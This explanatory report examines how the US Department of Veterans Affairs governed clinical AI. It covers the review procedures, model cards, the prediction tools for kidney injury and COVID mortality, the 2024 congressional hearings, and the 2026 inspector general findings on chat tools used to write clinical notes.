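Makridis and colleagues count this as a success for the questions. They are partly right, since veterans deserve a clear account of what a company will do with their scans, whether or not it uses AI. But there was no dangerous AI tool to catch, and an ordinary question about data might have worked just as well. The sponsor also withdrew voluntarily, so the case doesn't show a board using the answers to reject a study.

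One case can't show how many bad proposals the questions miss or how many good ones they delay. VA could find out by giving two groups of reviewers the same invented proposals, some with planted flaws, and letting only one group use the questions.

### The AI Oversight Committee and model cards

Much of a hospital's AI never goes before an IRB, because buying AI or building it to improve the hospital's own services doesn't count as research. According to the 2023 paper, such projects needed checks of their own. To provide them, VA created the AI Oversight Committee, a local body that it first piloted in Long Beach. According to slides that Alterovitz presented in April 2024, the committee reviews the ways AI enters a medical center, such as purchases and quality improvement projects, for compliance with the executive order.

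There is a good case for checking AI tools locally. NAII had told NIST that a model piloted in Los Angeles might not work as well on people in the Midwest or Florida. A hospital also has the most influence over a seller before it signs a contract. But a check before purchase can't catch a tool that gets worse later, which is why NAII had advised continuous monitoring. Alterovitz's slides don't list the committee's members or indicate whether it could block a purchase.

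The same slides propose model cards, short summaries of what a model does, for staff and for patients who are deciding whether to consent to its use. A useful card would describe the data the model learned from, how well it did in tests and where it tends to fail. Patients can refuse consent after reading a card, but a card cannot be used to stop or change the project as a whole.

For that to work, the patient has to understand the card and be offered a real choice. Alterovitz predicted on his slide that the cards "will improve transparency and understanding". VA could test this by asking patients a few questions after they read one. The cards would also do little for patients whose hospital uses AI in the background, for example to sort scans, without asking for their consent.

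### What became of the checks

By September 2024, VA had a national review with the power to stop AI. Worthington (2024) explained in *Department of Veterans Affairs Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* how the department would follow new White House rules. The person responsible for each AI use would fill in a short form and, if the rules applied, a longer questionnaire. Uses that could affect people's safety or rights would get a further review.

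Tools already in operation had until December 1, 2024, to meet the requirements. If a tool couldn't, VA could grant a one-year extension or a waiver, or take it out of use, if necessary by blocking its connection to VA's network. A council chaired by the deputy secretary would give final approval. But reviewers expected to do most of the first year's work by hand, and their scoring guide was still in development.

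The idea behind the Long Beach committee appears to have spread. Worthington reported that several of VHA's regional hospital networks had set up, or were setting up, AI Oversight Subcommittees to assess trustworthy AI practices. NAII was also working on a system for regional staff to help review AI in their own networks.

There is less evidence of the other checks. The compliance plan doesn't mention the planning checklist, although it lists an "AI Ethics Toolkit" with an assessment tool that may do a similar job. IRBs kept their role in research, but the plan doesn't mention the extra AI questions. The White House rules didn't cover most research. Model cards were still on a list of features to add to VA's internal AI inventory.

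A year later, in October 2025, VA still listed regional AI governance across VHA as something it had to establish. Its new strategy aimed for every high-impact use of AI to meet the latest federal risk standards, but did not mention bias or the six principles of 2023. In the meantime, VA's inspector general found that AI chat tools had reached clinical settings without the oversight needed to reduce their risks, according to Briefly's *VHA lacks 'formal mechanism' for mitigating clinical AI chatbot risks, watchdog says*.

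## How did he weigh benefits against risks to veterans, and what happened later?

In 2021, Alterovitz called for a balance between innovation, safety and trust, which suggests that a large enough benefit can justify some risk. But he also promised training meant to keep all AI work ethical, legal and up to standard, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA adopts new artificial intelligence strategy to ensure trustworthy use of technology* (2021). Those are minimum standards, and he didn't say how much risk would be acceptable in a useful tool.

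He wanted veterans to have a say in what AI was for. In his FedHealthIT interview, which GovForum carries, he said VA considered their input when choosing priority uses. He didn't explain how VA gathered it or whether anyone asked veterans which risks they would accept. A veteran who puts suicide prevention first might still object to a program that reads his therapist's notes.

### Predicting kidney injury

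Alterovitz's main early example of a benefit was a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can kill. Doctors often discover it only when blood tests show that the kidneys are already failing. VA and DeepMind Health, part of Google's AI company DeepMind, trained the model on the records of more than 700,000 patients from over 100 VA sites. It learned which patterns tend to come before an injury, so it could warn doctors about new patients.

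The model identified more than 90% of the most severe cases 48 hours sooner than usual care, according to Nextgov's *How VA is Applying Artificial Intelligence to Proactively Solve Veterans’ Problems* (2019). Alterovitz called this "a huge gain for us". The extra two days could give a doctor time to stop a drug that harms the kidneys.

The 90% figure covers only the most severe cases, though, and Alterovitz didn't tell Nextgov how often the model raised false alarms. That rate matters because a model that flagged every patient would catch every case but be useless. The article also gives no separate figure for women, who are scarce in VA's records.

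In October 2019 he went further, telling a conference that predicting something in advance means "you basically remove the disease from the world". GovCIO Media & Research's *Strategy for AI Development at VA Has Transformative Potential* also reported him saying that efforts to bring the model into clinics were under way, so he was describing what he hoped it would do. Prediction is only the first step in preventing a disease. Suppose 100 patients are heading for severe kidney injury and the model flags 90 of them. If doctors act in time for 60, and treatment works for half of those, 30 patients avoid the injury and 70 still have it.

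Alterovitz also used the project to show the harm delay can do. He told a conference in January 2020 that the agreement to share the data had taken "like two years", and that he wanted to speed up such agreements. His complaint is fair if the time went on paperwork, but less so if VA spent it deciding how to protect 700,000 patients' records.

### AI "to-go" during the pandemic

COVID-19 gave him a stronger reason to hurry. In July 2020 he compared AI "to-go" modules to restaurant meals packed for pickup, according to FedScoop's *Veterans Affairs experiments with AI ‘to-go’*. In *Gil Alterovitz*, Edwards (2020) quoted him as saying that developing AI the usual way was like a "meandering experience within a restaurant" and could take years to affect care.

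A module is an add-on to software that a hospital already uses. After vetting a module, VA would share a secure internal link, and the module would appear in the hospital's existing dashboard. By November 2020 more than a dozen VA sites were looking to pilot modules, and VA was turning the design into a general platform, as Nyczepir (2020) reported in *VA’s AI ‘to-go’ delivery model is morphing into a platform*. This was a sensible way to spread good tools quickly, but it makes vetting more important because a faulty module would spread just as fast.

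The first module helped doctors decide whether a veteran with COVID-19 should go into a hospital or intensive care, and estimated the veteran's chance of death. VA later piloted a tool that calculated the risk of dying within 120 days at 13 medical centers. It used two models, according to *VA rolls out AI COVID-19 patient mortality prediction tool at 13 hospitals* in Becker's Hospital Review. One used information VA already had, such as age, weight and existing illnesses. The other added lab results and vital signs from admission, which made it much more accurate. But those results aren't available until the patient is at the hospital, so they can't help a doctor decide over the phone whether someone should come in.

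A patient's predicted risk of death can also be a poor guide to whether they need care. Patients with a certain lung disease might have a low death rate because hospitals usually treat them aggressively. A program that learned from their records could rate a new patient with the disease as low-risk, and a doctor who relied on that rating might withhold the treatment that had kept the others alive.

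Alterovitz said the tool let people see the factors behind each prediction, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI is Driving Accessibility, Equity in VA Health Care*. That would help with this problem, because a doctor who saw lung disease lowering the score would have reason to distrust it.

### AI and human ability

These were narrow tools, but Alterovitz expected AI to go much further. Nextgov's *VA’s Artificial Intelligence Director Details AI Institute’s Early Efforts* (2020) reports that he said at the January 2020 conference that human intelligence would "at some point" intersect with artificial intelligence, and that in specific areas this was getting closer every day. Soon after that, he said, AI would "exponentially continue to grow beyond our capabilities", leaving people little time to realize how quickly things were changing. The article gives no date for these changes and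 describes practical preparations, such as new policies and faster partnerships.

In his known interviews, talks and testimony from these years, Alterovitz discussed risks to patients and their data, which were his job. None of them deals with catastrophic risks from AI, such as people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. That is still a noticeable gap, because he expected AI to exceed human abilities.

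By April 2023 ChatGPT had made AI familiar to the public. Alterovitz thought such tools were easy to use but needed more guidance. VA's technology office issued guidance that July, warning that generative AI brought "new risks and unknown consequences" that could badly affect veterans' privacy and safety.

### The House hearings of 2024

On January 29, 2024, Alterovitz and three VA colleagues testified before the House subcommittee that oversees the department's technology. The chairman, Matt Rosendale of Montana, complained that AI companies wanted Congress to focus on "speculative, civilizational threats" instead of practical problems. His own concern was privacy (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, transcript of *The Future of Data Privacy and Artificial Intelligence at VA*, 2024).

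VA had a poor record of protecting veterans' data. One medical center had mailed letters to 700 veterans with their Social Security numbers in place of their ZIP codes. Rosendale said such breaches belonged to "the stone age" compared with the risk from AI. Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa, a physician, replied in effect that AI was not necessarily the source of leaks and that people were often the weakest link. The letters support her point. But companies that train AI have already used much of the public data available, which gives them a new reason to want medical records.

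Keith Self of Texas asked what VA would do to a contractor that released veterans' data. According to the transcript, John Oswalt, a deputy chief information officer, answered that VA could cancel the contract and would probably refer "egregious activity" to the inspector general. The Dayton Daily News attributed the answer about canceling the contract to Alterovitz.

Self rightly found this inadequate. The threat of losing a $2 million contract would not deter a company that could sell the data for $10 million, and canceling the contract would not get the data back. Worthington, then VA's chief technology officer, said VA generally analyzed data on its own systems instead of sending it out, which is better protection.

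Alterovitz faced harder questions about whether veterans knew when AI was analyzing their records. He pointed to consent forms in research, the model cards VA was piloting, and a public list of AI uses on its website. But when Rosendale asked him to confirm that VA had no consistent way of telling veterans, he replied, "That is correct." The website was a weak substitute because a veteran would have to know to look there, and even then couldn't tell whether VA had used his records.

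Rosendale also asked about software that searches clinicians' notes for signs of suicide risk. He wanted to know how often it flagged the wrong person and what accuracy Alterovitz would accept. Alterovitz answered that a human always reviews the results, but gave no figures. Even a fairly accurate program can produce mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 veterans are at immediate risk, and the program flags 80 of them along with 5% of everyone else. It would flag 5,075 veterans, fewer than 2% of them correctly. Human reviewers could remove many of the false alarms, but only if they have time to read thousands of notes carefully.

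Rosendale also worried that veterans who knew about the software might tell their clinicians less. That is a drawback of the disclosure he was demanding, because a veteran who hides suicidal thoughts is harder to help. But secrecy is probably more dangerous, since veterans who found out about the software on their own might stop trusting their clinicians altogether.

Alterovitz said little about benefits. He said the institute was working on 15 to 20 projects, of which "maybe like three" were in use across the network. When Self asked about improvements in veterans' health, Alterovitz said some of the projects also involved efficiency and cost savings. He agreed that the three were producing significant results but didn't describe any of them.

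VA had better evidence for some tools it had bought. In his written testimony, Worthington cited a study in which GI Genius, a tool that points out possible polyps during a colonoscopy, halved the number of polyps that doctors missed.

Rosendale raised consent again at a second hearing on February 15, calling VA's use of AI without veterans' knowledge "dangerous" and "dishonest". Worthington said VA was working on the question with its ethics staff but had no date for a solution, according to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence at VA* (2024). Alterovitz, who spoke only briefly, thought VA was well ahead in medical devices and trustworthy AI but still working on tools that had to connect with several of its systems.

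Carolyn Clancy, a senior VHA official, gave the most cautious assessment. Asked whether AI could analyze tests more accurately than doctors, she said VA did not have that information. She also reported fewer suicide attempts and fewer deaths overall among veterans covered by REACH VET, a program that uses a model to predict suicide risk, but said it was hard to know how many of the avoided deaths would have been suicides.

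### Chat tools in VA's clinics

VA's largest expansion of AI came after Alterovitz left NAII, when other officials opened VA GPT, the department's own chat tool, to more than 100,000 employees. According to the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025), the pilot saved each user about 10 hours a month and cost $1.25 per user. That is very good value if the estimate is right, but the estimate leaves out any harm from mistakes.

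VA also gave its staff Microsoft's Copilot Chat and let them enter patients' information into both tools. A doctor might paste in a record of an appointment, ask for a clinical note, and copy the result into the veteran's file.

On January 15, 2026, the inspector general warned in a two-page memo that VA had introduced the tools without involving its National Center for Patient Safety. The memo described no case of harm, as Nieberg (2026) reported in *VA watchdog issues warning on AI use by medical staff*. A VA spokesman replied that clinicians used AI only for support and that staff always made the decisions about care. That is some protection, but a doctor who trusts an inaccurate summary can unknowingly make a wrong decision.

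The full report followed in June. The VA Office of Inspector General examined 135 prompts, or instructions to the chat tools, that employees had shared with one another. Seventy-nine were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarizing care. VA had not checked the prompts or what they produced, although wording can affect how many mistakes a tool makes.

To show the danger, the inspectors cited a study of AI-written clinical notes. The program made things up at a rate of 1.5%, and 44% of these errors were serious enough that they might affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. It also left out 3.5% of the sentences containing relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were serious. These figures are a reason to test VA's tools, but they don't measure how those tools perform. They also don't show whether AI does worse than tired doctors, who make mistakes in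 their notes too.

The inspectors' best argument was that VA treated similar tools differently. VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. It classed the scribe as "high-impact", the federal label for AI that can significantly affect people's health or rights, and therefore required testing before use and monitoring afterward. It didn't give the chat tools that label, although staff used them for much the same work. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools write new text, which may be wrong, instead of finding existing pages.

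VA also had no good way to learn about mistakes involving AI. Its patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors found none that mentioned AI. This is weak evidence that the tools are safe, because the reporting form had no category for AI and VA could not tell which notes AI had helped write. A nurse who found a wrong dose in a file might report a medication error without knowing that a chat tool had introduced it.

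The inspectors recommended that VA define which clinical uses are acceptable, consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and monitor AI risks through its patient safety programs. They did not tell VA to withdraw the tools. They had used Copilot Chat themselves to review interviews and documents, and checked its output against the originals.

VA accepted the first recommendation in principle and the other two in full, and set a target date of April 2027 for all three. It promised testing before use, continuing checks and penalties for misuse. After the January memo, it had already given the patient safety center a place on a committee that assesses AI, and the center planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. These changes are useful, but the deadline is more than a year after the first warning, and the tools are already in use.

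### The risk of not using AI

One VA leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to minimize bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Kimberly McManus, who became acting chief AI officer after Worthington, gave a reason for moving quickly in GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care*: "There is risk of not deploying technology." VA credited AI with helping to cut deaths from opioid overdoses by 22% and to find 21% more precancerous lesions during colonoscopies. David Shulkin, a former VA secretary who now advises health care companies on technology, also told Nieberg that the January memo was no reason to slow down.

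They are right that caution can lead to deaths. If a tool finds lesions that doctors would otherwise miss, some patients will develop cancer while VA waits to introduce it. But the gains McManus cited came from applications built for particular medical problems, so they are little evidence of whether a general chat tool is safe. The main loss from delaying the chat tools would be staff time. VA could avoid much of that loss by letting employees use them for administrative work while it tests the most common clinical prompts, starting with those for writing notes.
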